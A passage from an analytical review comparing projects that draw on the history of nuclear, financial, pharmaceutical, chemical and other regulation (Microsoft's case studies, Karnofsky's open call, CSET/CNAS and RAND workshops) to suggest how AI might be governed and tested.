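The last row shows a real difference. Ho and colleagues treat CERN as a precedent for a joint project in which leading researchers would work on AI safety with plenty of computing power and access to advanced models, while Microsoft uses it as an example of shared infrastructure. A safety project on CERN's scale would need access to the inner workings of models from companies such as Microsoft's partner OpenAI, while a program for wider access would mostly give such companies more users. Ho and colleagues also examine the risks of their proposals in more detail. For instance, they worry that a large safety project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and that wider access could spread dangerous abilities.

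Thinking in terms of functions avoids a problem in the 2023 debate, when critics could dismiss a proposal for inspections just by pointing out that AI is not uranium. But functions are harder to separate from institutions than Microsoft's scheme implies. States accepted the IAEA's inspectors partly because the same agency helped them with nuclear power. If one body inspects AI developers and another provides computing power, a government can accept the computing power and still refuse inspections.

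Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote the book's theory chapter, offers a better way to choose. She draws on Robert Keohane's idea that states create international organisations to share information, to give states more to lose by breaking rules, and to make cooperation easier. She suggests that governments first identify their most urgent problem. If they do not agree that AI is dangerous, they may need something like the IPCC. If they agree on the danger and good practice would avert it, a body that sets standards may be enough. If they expect some states to defy the standards, they need the kind of outside pressure that ICAO and FATF rely on. Her advice, like Vermeer's, is conditional. Morse accepts that governments can pursue several goals at once, but she warns that they cannot achieve every goal together and may have to trade one off against another.

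### What Microsoft left out of the first synthesis

In its opening chapter, Microsoft calls the IPCC "an exemplary model" for building scientific consensus. It repeats Liverman and Sokona's point that the panel is most useful when it answers questions from the UN climate negotiations, and suggests that government AI safety institutes could direct research in the same way. It omits their complaint that people who want an IPCC for AI sometimes idealise or misunderstand the original. It also omits two of their questions that directly concern companies: whether the most important knowledge about AI is in open, peer-reviewed literature, and how a panel could use what companies know without conflicts of interest. A scientific panel on AI could copy the IPCC's procedures and still lack the evidence it needs if developers have not published it.

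Microsoft's opening chapter leaves out more of the financial chapter. It describes FATF's peer reviews as nimble and effective, and takes the FSB as one of its two models for managing global risks. Skinner writes that FATF has had more trouble than the Basel Committee in getting countries to comply, and that the effect of the FSB's early warnings is difficult to judge. The favourable view of FATF comes from Morse, who has written a book about its blacklists and finds that they push countries to improve because banks charge more to deal with a listed country. Both experts may be right, since FATF deals with many more reluctant governments than the Basel Committee does and could be effective given how hard its job is. But Microsoft repeats only the favourable view, and it omits Skinner's concern about unelected officials. That concern applies to Microsoft's own plan, which would give much of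 the work of writing standards to a network of safety institutes and outside experts, including people from industry.

### Licences for data centres

Microsoft's plan for the gravest risks has three stages:

1. AI safety institutes in different countries agree on safety standards and ways of testing.
2. Developers notify their home government before they train a highly capable model. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power check that their customers have done so and file their own reports, much as banks must report on large transactions. Governments then share the information.
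3. Governments license the computing companies, which may serve only those developers of highly capable models whose home government has approved them.

Microsoft's proposal borrows from ICAO and FATF the idea that an international group writes the standards while each government applies them at home. It leaves out the most distinctive part of the IAEA, inspectors who answer to an international body. Microsoft argues that many countries would fear leaks of sensitive information if foreign regulators inspected their developers. The fear is reasonable, but nuclear inspections have guarded against leaks, for example with soft covers that let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. Without outside inspectors, a government that wanted its own companies to win could approve their models too easily, and other countries would struggle to find out.

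Microsoft's interests are mixed. It rents out computing power on an enormous scale, so it was proposing a licence that it would itself have to obtain. A firm that only wanted to avoid regulation would not have done that. But a large company can more easily afford the compliance staff that a licence requires than a small rival can.

The case studies cannot have been the origin of the plan's central idea, because Microsoft had already proposed it in a policy blueprint of May 2023, five months before the workshop. In that blueprint, Microsoft called for licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them, and borrowed from banking the duty to know one's customers. The five histories are therefore not five independent reasons for the idea. The workshop may still have improved the details, and the international parts of the plan owe something to the experts' accounts of ICAO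 and FATF.

### The second program: eight fields that test for safety

In December 2024 Microsoft brought together specialists from eight fields, this time to discuss testing. Civil aviation, nuclear energy and finance had also been in the first program, and the other five were new. Amanda Craig Deckard, a senior director of public policy at Microsoft, says in the last episode of the company's 2025 podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that it added the new fields based on feedback on the first program. In a June 2025 blog post with the same title as the white paper, Microsoft sorts most of the fields by how they test.

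Microsoft describes civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals as fields with strict testing before use. These regimes often grew out of well-documented failures, and Microsoft credits them with strong assurance of safety but considers them expensive and slow to adapt. Strictness can vary considerably within this group. American regulators must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, yet they certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving many of the checks to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Many medical devices reach American patients without a new clinical trial, because the maker only has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Some metal hip implants came to market this way, and the manufacturer of one widely used model recalled it in 2010.

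Paul Alp wrote Microsoft's case study on aviation, Mateo Aboy and Timo Minssen wrote the one on medical devices, and Pablo Cantero and Gerónimo Poletto Antonacci wrote the one on nuclear energy.

Microsoft contrasts these fields with cybersecurity and banking, where the thing being tested depends heavily on its changing surroundings. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA who wrote the cybersecurity case, traces the problem to the 1960s, when several people first shared one computer and military customers began to worry about secrets. Sixty years later, he writes, experts are still looking for an answer. In 1983 the Pentagon published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading trusted computer systems, but an evaluation could take so long that the manufacturer was selling a newer version by the end.

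Software companies came to rely more on finding flaws after release. Outside researchers report flaws privately so that the company can fix them, and some companies pay for these reports. Craig Deckard suggests that these practices may have developed because hardly anyone tested software thoroughly before it went on sale.

In the last two cases, Alta Charo and Andy Greenfield wrote about genome editing and Jennifer Dionne about nanoscience. Both are general-purpose technologies like AI, and their dangers depend so much on the application that testing the technology in general would reveal little. Nanoparticles behave differently in a medicine, a phone and a building material. Editing a patient's blood cells is a medical treatment that drug regulators must approve, while editing a crop raises other questions that countries answer differently. In 2018 the European Union's highest court put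 gene-edited crops under strict rules for genetically modified organisms, and American officials announced that they would not regulate many such crops.

Microsoft concludes that officials should test complete AI products in the setting where they are used, as well as the underlying models. The same model needs different tests when it drafts letters than when it gives medical advice. But some dangers come from the model itself, whatever the product. For example, a regulator of medical software should not be the one to discover that a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. Craig Deckard agrees that both kinds of test are necessary, though she sees a larger gap in tests of products.

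### Testing before release or watching afterwards

Regulators have limited staff and money, so effort they spend on pre-deployment testing can't go to post-market monitoring, which looks for harm once people are using a product. Nobody at Microsoft's workshop seems to have wanted only one of the two, but a field tends to develop the habits, laws and budgets for one and neglect the other. The experts agreed that such early choices are hard to undo.

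Testing beforehand is not enough because trials can easily miss rare harms. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000 and its maker tries it on 3,000 people. The chance that nobody in the trial dies of it is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%, so the drug will probably look safe. If ten million people then take it, it will kill about 1,000 of them. The maker would need a trial of about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such death, and doctors might attribute a single death to another cause.

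#### Pharmaceuticals

American drug regulation developed through disasters. A poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the 1938 law did not specify which tests companies had to do, but officials could block a drug or demand more data. In 1961 doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative, was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Congress tightened the law in 1962, requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

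In *The History and Evolution of Testing in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, Daniel Benamouzig and Daniel Carpenter use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must carry out a minimum of experiments and the state may veto the product based on the results. The veto gives the company a strong reason to pay for good evidence, because it earns nothing from the drug until officials approve it.

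That reason largely disappears once a drug is approved. Craig Deckard reports, citing the pharmaceutical experts, that companies do not always complete the studies that regulators require after a drug goes on sale, and that regulators lack the resources to pursue them all. For example, the FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then millions of people had taken it. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power to order studies after approval, nearly seventy years after it first required tests before approval.

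#### Bank stress tests

A bank stress test checks whether an operating bank could survive a crisis. In *The Evolving Use of Bank Stress Tests*, Kathryn Judge describes the usual procedure. The regulator invents a scenario, such as a deep recession with high unemployment and falling house prices. The bank hands over its data, and the regulator uses its own model to estimate how the bank would do. The method became important in the financial crisis of 2008. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks, told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, and published the results.

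In a simplified example, a bank has $1,000 billion of assets, weighted by risk, and $120 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Its capital ratio is 12%. In the test's scenario, it loses $70 billion on loans and earns $30 billion, so its capital drops to $80 billion and its ratio to 8%. Under rules the Federal Reserve adopted in 2020, the bank then has to hold the basic minimum of 4.5%, plus about four percentage points to cover this drop and an allowance for dividends. If it holds less, it faces limits on what it pays shareholders.

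This makes stress tests an awkward example for Microsoft, which writes that testing in fields such as this one may serve to produce insights about risk rather than mainly to trigger enforcement. That describes some uses of stress tests, but the tests also affect banks enough that, on Christmas Eve 2024, a group of banks and business organisations sued the Federal Reserve over "vacillating and unexplained requirements and restrictions on bank capital" (Reason, 2024). Stress tests are adaptive, because regulators can change the scenario every year, and they are also binding. By contrasting strict with adaptive testing, Microsoft overlooks this combination, which might suit AI well.

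| | Pharmaceuticals | Bank stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The company, with the regulator checking its data | The regulator, with data from the bank |
| When | Mostly before sale | Repeatedly, while the bank operates |
| Result of failing | The company may not sell the drug | The bank must hold more capital or pay out less |
| What the test tends to miss | Rare or slow harms | Dangers missing from the scenario, and banks outside the program |

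The last weakness mattered in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The bank had grown so quickly that its first official stress test was not due until 2024, and the Federal Reserve's recent scenarios had assumed falling rates. An AI evaluation has the same weakness if its designers consider only the misuse they have already seen.

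Regulators must also decide how much to reveal about a test. The banks in the lawsuit wanted to know how the Federal Reserve's models worked, which is a fair request from companies that have to obey the result. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a British research group, generally favours more disclosure but warns that there can be too much, because banks that know the exact model can rearrange their holdings to pass without becoming safer. Similarly, an AI developer that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them. *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, a separate case study written for Karnofsky's open call, finds that banks have not gamed the tests to any great extent, and attributes much of the tests' force to the independence of central banks. It also concedes that it is hard to prove the tests prevent crises.

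#### Choosing between them for AI

AI developers have one advantage over drug companies: they can put millions of questions to a model at little cost before release. But users will try things no tester imagined and connect the model to tools and data the developer never saw. Developers also keep changing their models, as banks keep changing their holdings, so a single approval soon goes out of date.

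Whether monitoring can make up for weak testing depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the harm. If a model running on a company's own computers starts giving bad legal advice, the company can correct or withdraw it, and the early victims may get compensation. The company cannot recall instructions for a biological weapon, or an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Drug-style regulation, with a veto before release, therefore suits the gravest dangers and the releases that are hardest to reverse. Repeated binding tests, like those used in banking, suit most other uses of a model that its developer still controls.

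### Three qualities of a good test, and a missing one

Microsoft draws from the eight cases three qualities that make a test reliable enough to govern with. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon shows what each requires:

- *Rigor* means defining exactly what the test measures and why. The testers have to decide what counts as help, and whether to compare the model with an expert, a textbook or a search engine.
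- *Standardization* means that different people carry out the test in the same accepted way, so that two laboratories examining the same model should reach similar results.
- *Interpretability* means that whoever makes the decision knows what a result implies and where it stops being valid. An official who reads that a model scored 60% needs to know whether that is a reason to delay its release.

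These are sensible demands, and AI testing often falls short of all three. But they all concern the test itself, not who runs it or what happens when a model fails. In Benamouzig and Carpenter's account, the whole system of drug testing depends on the state's power to refuse approval. Microsoft keeps their description of strict testing before sale, and its podcast includes Carpenter's point that trials also establish whether a drug works and at what dose. But Microsoft presents the veto as one side of a trade-off, in which strict regimes provide safety but are slower and more expensive.

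The two professors also write that the modern biotech industry is inseparable from the testing regimes that govern it, a larger claim that does not fit this trade-off. Doctors and patients cannot judge a new drug for themselves, so a company with a good one gains from a system that keeps bad ones off the market. If AI is similar, a strict regime could help the industry grow, particularly in hospitals and other places where mistakes have serious consequences. Microsoft makes a similar argument, that trust in testing will lead more people to adopt AI, but it hopes to earn that trust through better methods and shared standards, and it does not propose a veto in its June 2025 summary.

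The August 2025 white paper ends with recommendations to policymakers on improving AI testing and governance. Craig Deckard had explained the company's position three weeks earlier. Deckard wanted investment in testing before and after release, and much more attention to finished products, and argued that standard methods would help small firms that cannot design their own tests. Deckard also called for partnerships between companies and governments, and praised the international network of AI safety institutes, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a pilot scheme in Singapore that paired companies using AI with specialist testers.

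This program is milder than the book's. In May 2024 Microsoft wanted governments to approve highly capable models and license the computing companies behind them. A year later it was mostly asking for better tests and more cooperation. The cases do not explain the change, since four of the eight fields require official approval before use. American politics had changed in the meantime. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the previous president's order requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. Microsoft does not give this as a reason, and may simply have been answering a narrower question.

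### How much the sponsorship matters

Microsoft is open about one purpose of the work, stating on the podcast's web page that learning from other fields has helped shape its own approach and its "contributions to public policy discussions". It has also acted on the advice about partnerships. In May 2026 it announced agreements with the American center and Britain's AI Security Institute to test its most advanced models and assess their safeguards. Outside testing is a real improvement on a company testing its own models, but Microsoft chose to enter these partnerships, whereas a drug maker cannot choose whether the FDA reviews its trials.

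There are still good reasons for Microsoft's design. The contributors include a former head of CERN and a vice-chair of the IPCC. They signed their chapters, so they had reputations to protect, and readers know whom to question. Microsoft also published the cases separately from its own conclusions, so readers can see that Skinner was less impressed by the FSB than Microsoft was, and that Liverman and Sokona worried about conflicts of interest. Readers can't make this kind of comparison when a single author, such as Vermeer, condenses four histories into one report.

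However, the experts' independence did not extend to the choice of fields, where the sponsor's influence is hardest to see. The second program has no case on credit rating agencies, which before 2008 gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. The banks that created the investments paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency. The open-call study on stress tests compares these agencies to the firms that now audit AI. This is the most relevant precedent for testing in the AI industry, where developers often pay for their own evaluations, and Microsoft could have asked another specialist to write a case on it.

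## Studies of industry standards: a paid open call and the CSET and CNAS workshops

In 2023, Karnofsky had asked for stories of failure as well as success. He gave the credit rating agencies as an example, a case that Microsoft left out.

A safety requirement is useful only if companies accept it and someone competent checks that they follow it. The rating agencies illustrate this problem, which the nuclear histories barely cover. Firms that make drugs, run banks or handle dangerous chemicals have long experience with such requirements and checks, much of it without any treaty or international agency. Karnofsky sought lessons for AI from that experience through a paid open call, and CSET and CNAS did so through workshops.

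### The theory behind the call

Karnofsky expected AI safety standards to take hold gradually. A government agency, a nonprofit or an industry group would publish one. It might require companies to test models for a dangerous capability and to hold back any model that has it until they have certain protections. Some companies would promise to comply because they agreed with the standard, because employees or investors wanted it, or because they hoped to put pressure on competitors. Breaking the promise would be embarrassing. Over the years the standard would become stricter, and governments could eventually turn it into law.

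AI companies took the first steps quickly. Anthropic published a conditional policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. The later steps are more doubtful. Case studies can test whether companies keep such promises when it costs them money, and whether a voluntary standard leads to stricter law or gives legislators an excuse to do nothing.

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and joined the company in early 2025. He thanked her and 11 other people for help with the call. His connection to the industry probably affected which subjects were studied more than what the studies found. A call built around standards that companies might adopt voluntarily was bound to attract more studies of industry codes than of outright bans.

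### What applicants had to write

Most standards are fairly light, and Karnofsky preferred standards for dangerous work, such as biosafety rules for laboratories or the FDA's requirements for drugs. He also wanted cases where checking compliance takes judgement. An inspector can easily see whether hens have the required space, but finding out what an AI model could do if misused takes inventiveness. SA8000, a standard for working conditions, is closer to this because it calls for auditors to hold interviews away from the factory with trade unions and dismissed workers.

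Every applicant received the same list of questions. Who started the standard, and did they do so before or after a disaster? Who audits the companies, how much can the auditors see, and what stops a company from gaming the audits? How much of the industry complies, at what cost, and what happens to a company that stops complying? Did the standard reduce the risk it was meant for, and did it influence later law?

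Open Philanthropy paid for the studies on Karnofsky's recommendation. It usually offered $75 an hour or more for up to 50 hours of work, so a 50-hour study at the minimum rate cost $3,750. Authors did not have to be experts in the field. They could read, search online, interview people who knew the subject, and use language models for research as long as they cited something more reliable. Karnofsky expected each study to run 10 to 50 pages, with the main points in the first few.

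He wrote a short study himself, on farm animal welfare, based on a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who directed Open Philanthropy's grants in that field. Some welfare standards mostly describe what farmers already do, and nearly all farmers join them, while stricter ones have fewer members. People who revise a standard usually try to keep about as many members as it already has, so the first version can determine how strict later ones will be. Bollard also pointed out that a false promise carries legal risk even when nobody audits it, because a company that lies about its standards may be defrauding its customers or shareholders.

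### Several dozen studies and no synthesis

The call produced several dozen studies, though a few authors worked unpaid or adapted work written for another purpose. In June 2024 Karnofsky posted a spreadsheet linking to the studies whose authors had agreed to publication. He had found the studies helpful and had hoped to write up his reflections, but this had taken so long that he released the list without the write-up. He does not appear to have published a synthesis since, though he went on to promote conditional standards under the name "if-then commitments".

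Without a synthesis, the studies have been easy to overlook. In a later online discussion among people working on AI safety, one participant thought a whole group of the studies had never been released, until another pointed to the spreadsheet. Outsiders also cannot tell how many authors refused permission, or whether their findings would change what readers conclude from the rest.

### Chemical companies grade themselves

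*Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, by Moritz von Knebel, covers the case that most closely matches Karnofsky's theory. It traces Responsible Care, a chemical industry program, from its origins in the 1980s. Dow Canada had found that people within six kilometres of its plants judged the company on its own record, while people farther away judged it by their opinion of the whole industry. One careless firm could therefore damage all the others. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical association made Responsible Care compulsory for its members, and its American counterpart adopted the program a few years later. The industry hoped to regain the public's trust and avoid stricter laws.

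Enforcement was weak for more than a decade. Companies graded themselves once a year on a scale from 1, for no action, to 6, for reviewing practices they already had. From 1996 they could volunteer for a review by their peers, and about 60% did, but the results were not routinely made public. The American association did not decide to require outside certification until 2003, and even then each company chose its own auditor. By the early 2000s the association had not expelled any members for breaking the rules.

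Von Knebel notes that this could mean everyone complied, but the pollution records make that hard to believe. He cites one statistical study in which members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. In another, economists compared members' plants with similar plants owned by other firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% on average. Members also had fewer government inspections, so the program may have shielded them from some legal enforcement without making them cleaner.

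The evidence for the program is weaker than von Knebel suggests when he calls it mixed. The bad results come from comparisons with non-members. The good results are the industry's own figures showing falling injuries and emissions, which better technology would probably have brought anyway. He also thinks the program helped in ways that are hard to measure, for instance because large companies taught small ones how to control emissions. Both comparisons mostly cover the years when members graded themselves, so they provide little evidence about a voluntary standard with outside audits. But a 2019 study he cites found no discernible effect of outside certification on emissions.

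The program did influence the law. After the attacks of September 2001, the American association added a Security Code, under which companies sort their plants into four levels of risk and look for weaknesses, starting with the most dangerous plants. The later federal rules on protecting chemical plants from terrorists, known as CFATS, used very similar risk levels and vulnerability assessments, but officials enforced them with government inspectors instead of the industry's method. Congress let the legal authority for these rules lapse in July 2023, while the voluntary code stayed in place.

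#### Is a weak first standard better than none?

Von Knebel suggests that AI companies may do well to start with fairly weak standards and improve them, because Responsible Care changed so much over time. He sees little danger of getting stuck with a bad first version. Bollard's account of animal welfare supports the opposite conclusion.

The timeline supports Bollard, at least for a fast-moving technology. The American chemical industry took about 15 years to move from self-grading to compulsory outside audits, and did so under pressure. Laws already covered about 13% of the program's requirements in its early years and about 75% by 2000, so members could hardly claim to be doing more than they had to. A weak AI standard might improve in the same way if legislators keep up the pressure, but the chemical case gives little reason to expect it to improve otherwise.

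Von Knebel's two other suggestions are easier to accept. He thinks liability for harm could give AI companies a strong incentive to join a program, as lower insurance premiums did for some chemical firms. He would also focus more on winning over the leading developers than on recruiting a whole industry, since a handful of companies build the most powerful models.

### Inspectors and licences

*Case Study*, von Knebel's account of IAEA safeguards, explains that the agency used to judge its work by how many of its inspection goals it had met. Before 1991, Iraq scored 100% on this measure despite the secret weapons program that Baker describes, because inspectors mostly checked whether its reports were correct, not whether they were complete. An AI evaluator who tests only the models that a company submits could make the same mistake, because the company may be using a more capable model internally.

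Von Knebel draws 13 lessons for AI from the agency. One is to set a threshold like the agency's "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb. Developers who used less than a certain amount of computing power would have lighter duties, which would spare small firms. But the threshold would need constant revision because AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

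He also attributes the agency's wide membership to its equal treatment of states. Findlay, who warned Microsoft about a division between "haves" and "have nots", is describing a different part of the system. About 178 states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose what to submit for inspection. If an AI agency copied this arrangement, the countries with the most advanced models would probably be able to choose what it inspected.

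*Canadian biorisk regulation*, which Hadshar wrote for the consultancy Arb Research in response to Karnofsky's call, examines how Canada regulates work with dangerous microbes. The forum version, *A case study of regulation done well?* (2023), explains that a laboratory needs a licence to work with listed human pathogens and toxins under a 2009 law that came into full effect in 2015. The laboratory must also meet the Canadian Biosafety Standard, and some offences carry criminal penalties. Legislators put the licence requirement in the law and most of the technical detail in the Standard, which officials can update more easily.

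This division would suit AI because test methods for AI go out of date quickly. The licence also applies regardless of who funds the work. In the United States, by contrast, many rules on risky biological research cover only laboratories that take federal money, and a similar rule for AI would not cover the companies that build the leading models.

Whether Canada's system works well is less clear. Hadshar gives arguments on both sides but spent only about 16 hours on the study, relying mainly on government documents and a conversation with someone at the Canadian Centre for Biosecurity. Regulators know their own rules best, but they are a poor source on whether those rules fail. In January 2021 the government dismissed two scientists from its own high-security laboratory in Winnipeg after an investigation into security breaches.

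Hadshar (2023) spent about 40 hours on *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity*, a broader survey of the field, and interviewed experts for it. The survey does not name them because Hadshar had not asked for permission to cite them. Anonymous experts may speak more freely, but readers can't check what they said or whether they had a stake in it.

Another participant spent about six weeks on the Basel Accords, the bank capital rules that more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted in some form. The committee behind them began work after a German bank failed in 1974 and left American banks with losses, but it did not produce the first accord until 1988. Its members already agreed on what a banking crisis was and wanted to avoid another. American officials also had a commercial motive, because they feared that looser rules were giving Japanese banks an advantage. The participant concluded that an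 AI standard of this kind would need far more groundwork first, though voluntary standards could help develop the people and organisations needed. Such a slow process cannot be relied on to hold back AI in the meantime.

### When nobody knows how to verify safety

A reader of Karnofsky's call objected that the most useful cases would be fields where people did not yet know how to verify safety. Nobody knows how to show that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. The reader asked for examples of standard-writers who admitted they could not produce a checklist and told companies to supply their own evidence.

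A member of the committee that writes standards for the European Union's AI Act thought this worry was exaggerated. The member argued that if experts cannot agree on any way to verify a product, the standard will contain no way for it to comply, and a company that must comply by law cannot sell it. This argument holds where the law forbids sale without proof of safety, although the member conceded that the AI Act gives companies some other routes to market. It doesn't apply to voluntary standards, because a company that can't meet one can ignore it.

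The published cases meet the objection only in part. Chemical companies knew how to measure what came out of their chimneys but lacked a strong enough reason to reduce it. Canadian officials know a good deal about keeping a listed microbe inside a laboratory. The IAEA's experience in Iraq comes closer, because inspectors wrongly thought they knew how to verify compliance. But even they could rely on the fact that a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas dangerous and harmless AI models run on the same chips.

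Two other studies on Karnofsky's list concern probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed partly to estimate how often reactors would melt down without waiting for meltdowns to happen. Engineers list the chains of failures that could cause an accident and estimate the chance of each. Suppose a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in every 1,000 starts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million starts. If the pumps also share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 starts, the reactor loses cooling about 100 times as often. The method can reveal a weakness like this before it causes an accident. But it requires knowing the parts and how often they fail, and nobody has such a record for the inner workings of a large AI model.

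Offshore oil better fits the reader's request. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then began requiring each operator to write a safety case, a documented argument that its installation is safe enough. The regulator can reject a safety case without having a complete checklist, but its staff must be able to find flaws in the company's argument. For AI, they would have to understand the model about as well as the people who built it.

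### Five industries in one working group

CSET and CNAS started before Karnofsky and held workshops instead of commissioning papers. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes five sessions between July and October 2022. Members came from universities, companies, nonprofits and government bodies, and most had worked on AI. Invited speakers presented cases on banking, worker safety, cybersecurity, sustainable buildings and medical devices. The speakers included a financial lawyer, a doctor, a former FDA official and a safety executive from the waste and recycling industry. In the last session the group looked for common themes.

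Delay was one of them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers, takes a new rule through seven stages. Congress's auditors found that this took more than seven years on average between 1981 and 2010, and workers or businesses nearly always challenge the finished rule in court. Voluntary guidance can also be slow. NIST, the US standards agency, took four years to finish the first update of its cybersecurity framework, which Narayanan and colleagues consider too slow for AI.

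Compliance is also expensive, particularly for small firms. American regulations often refer to private standards that are under copyright, so a business may have to pay hundreds of dollars to read a rule it must obey, or travel to Washington to see a paper copy. To help small businesses comply, OSHA offers free visits on request from consultants who do not report violations to inspectors, and it pauses inspections while the business fixes any problems. Under a similar scheme, an AI company that found a problem in its own model would have more reason to ask for help, but the pause in inspections would have to be short if the model were already in use.

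Companies also look for the easiest way to comply. One speaker explained that banks have some choice over the mix of funds they keep to absorb losses, and typically use as much debt as the standard allows because debt is more profitable. Companies may likewise choose the most lenient certifier, which is what went wrong with the rating agencies. Narayanan and colleagues want accreditation bodies to check the certifiers. Such checks would have helped Responsible Care, though they would not have solved the problem that the company pays its auditor.

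A maker can win approval for a new medical device by comparing it with an older one. Many small changes, each acceptable by itself, can therefore leave the latest device with little in common with the original that regulators tested, a problem known as "predicate creep". AI models change more often than pacemakers do, and a model can behave differently in a new setting even when nobody has altered it. The report therefore urges agencies to decide beforehand which changes should trigger new tests.

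The group's best example of a successful voluntary standard is LEED, a standard for sustainable buildings managed by a private nonprofit. Property developers adopted it without any legal duty to do so because the label impressed customers and efficient buildings saved money. The second motive is largely missing for the gravest dangers of AI, since preventing a catastrophe doesn't lower a company's bills. Researchers have also found that LEED's link to environmental outcomes may be weaker than people once thought.

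### The 11 recommendations

The working group's six findings led to 11 recommendations, nearly all for American institutions.

| Finding | Main cases | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Links between systems can spread failures | Banking, cybersecurity | Operators of critical infrastructure track how their AI systems depend on others; federal guidance asks agencies to do the same |
| Testing should match the risk and continue as systems change | Medical devices | The Pentagon sets triggers for stricter tests; agencies re-test changed systems and share their methods |
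| Small firms need help | Worker safety | Congress creates a pilot compliance assistance office in the Commerce Department |
| Third parties can remove barriers | Worker safety, buildings | The White House budget office orders a study of accreditation; professional bodies pay for access to standards, protect whistleblowers and collect anonymous reports of risks |
| Some governance can work without regulation | Banking, cybersecurity, buildings | G7 countries discuss a version of FATF for AI; NIST opens an online portal for technical news |
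| Standards need coordination and regular checks | Worker safety, cybersecurity, buildings | Standards bodies meet twice a year; NIST supports facilities for trying out AI standards |

The proposal for an AI version of FATF is the boldest. Narayanan and colleagues report that 72 of the 98 countries on FATF's public lists had improved their money-laundering controls and been removed. They want similar lists for AI that would name companies as well as countries. But according to Morse in the Microsoft book, FATF's lists work because banks charge more to deal with a listed country. A listed AI company would face little more than bad publicity unless cloud providers, insurers or large customers treated it in a similar way, and the report does not explain why they would.

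Several of the other recommendations depended on President Biden's executive order on AI, which came out a month before the report. They lost much of their basis when the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Any regulator could still use the more general advice, such as re-testing systems after important changes.

### Many authors or one room

An author who has 50 hours to study one standard can examine it in much more depth than a group that hears about it in a single session. Von Knebel went beyond the chemical industry's own statistics and used studies that compared members with non-members. Narayanan and colleagues had to cover five industries in one report, and they relied on what a speaker told the group for some of their facts. They also give one agreed set of findings, so a reader can't tell whether the lawyer and the former regulator disagreed.

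The workshop brought in people who had approved devices or run safety programs, while Karnofsky's call was open to newcomers. The workshop also reached a conclusion and addressed each recommendation to someone who could act on it, whereas Karnofsky's spreadsheet gives a busy official dozens of documents and no guide to them. The two projects are not fully independent, since Open Philanthropy paid for the call and has also funded CSET.

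Karnofsky's shared questions still allow a proper comparison, though nobody seems to have made one. The table compares cases from both projects on only two of these questions: who checks compliance and what a failure can lead to.

| Standard | Who checks | Most serious consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, since 2003 | An auditor the company chooses | Expulsion from the trade association |
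| IAEA safeguards | The agency's own inspectors | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Canadian pathogen rules | Government inspectors | Loss of the licence, or prosecution |
| OSHA rules | Government inspectors, usually without warning | Mostly fines |
| LEED | Reviewers linked to the nonprofit behind the standard | No certificate for the building |

In the two voluntary programs, a company that fails to meet the standard can keep operating. That is tolerable for an office block that uses too much water, but much less so for a chemical plant near a town. The conditional standard Karnofsky had in mind would require a company to hold back a dangerous model, but if it were voluntary, the company could leave the program and release the model anyway. Of these five, only Canada's rules let a regulator stop the dangerous work by withdrawing permission for it.

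## Workshops and commissioned essays that apply history to future scenarios

At a 2024 workshop run by RAND and the Long Run Institute, Lempert and colleagues described two imaginary worlds of 2045 and asked participants to explain how society had got there. They then gave participants some economic history to help them question their own explanations. The organisers wanted a set of choices for governments to consider soon. Karnofsky's authors and the CSET and CNAS working group, by contrast, looked for past arrangements that AI regulators might copy. Allen and Chan had graded past governments, and Vermeer matched kinds of AI to older models.

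They combined history with backcasting for two reasons. Comparing an imagined change with real ones should make speculation more realistic. History should also free the imagination, because the present often differs enormously from the past, and the future may differ as much from the present. These aims can conflict, since someone who has just read about the slow spread of electricity may find a sudden change harder to take seriously.

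### Twelve people and two versions of 2045

The workshop took place on 12 June 2024 at RAND's Washington office. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff, policy experts and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had ties to RAND or the Long Run Institute, for instance through advisory boards. A RAND centre endowed by Frederick Pardee paid for the work.

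The organisers supplied both scenarios because the participants had no time to write their own. They adapted *Rising Choir* from a winning entry in a competition held by Existential Hope, a project that promotes hopeful visions of the future. In it, people use an AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. to decide everything from where to put drinking fountains to the terms of treaties. There are two humanoid robots per person, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. RAND staff wrote *The Singularis* as a less decentralised alternative, in which AI-enhanced and ordinary humans live in harmony and work ten hours a week.

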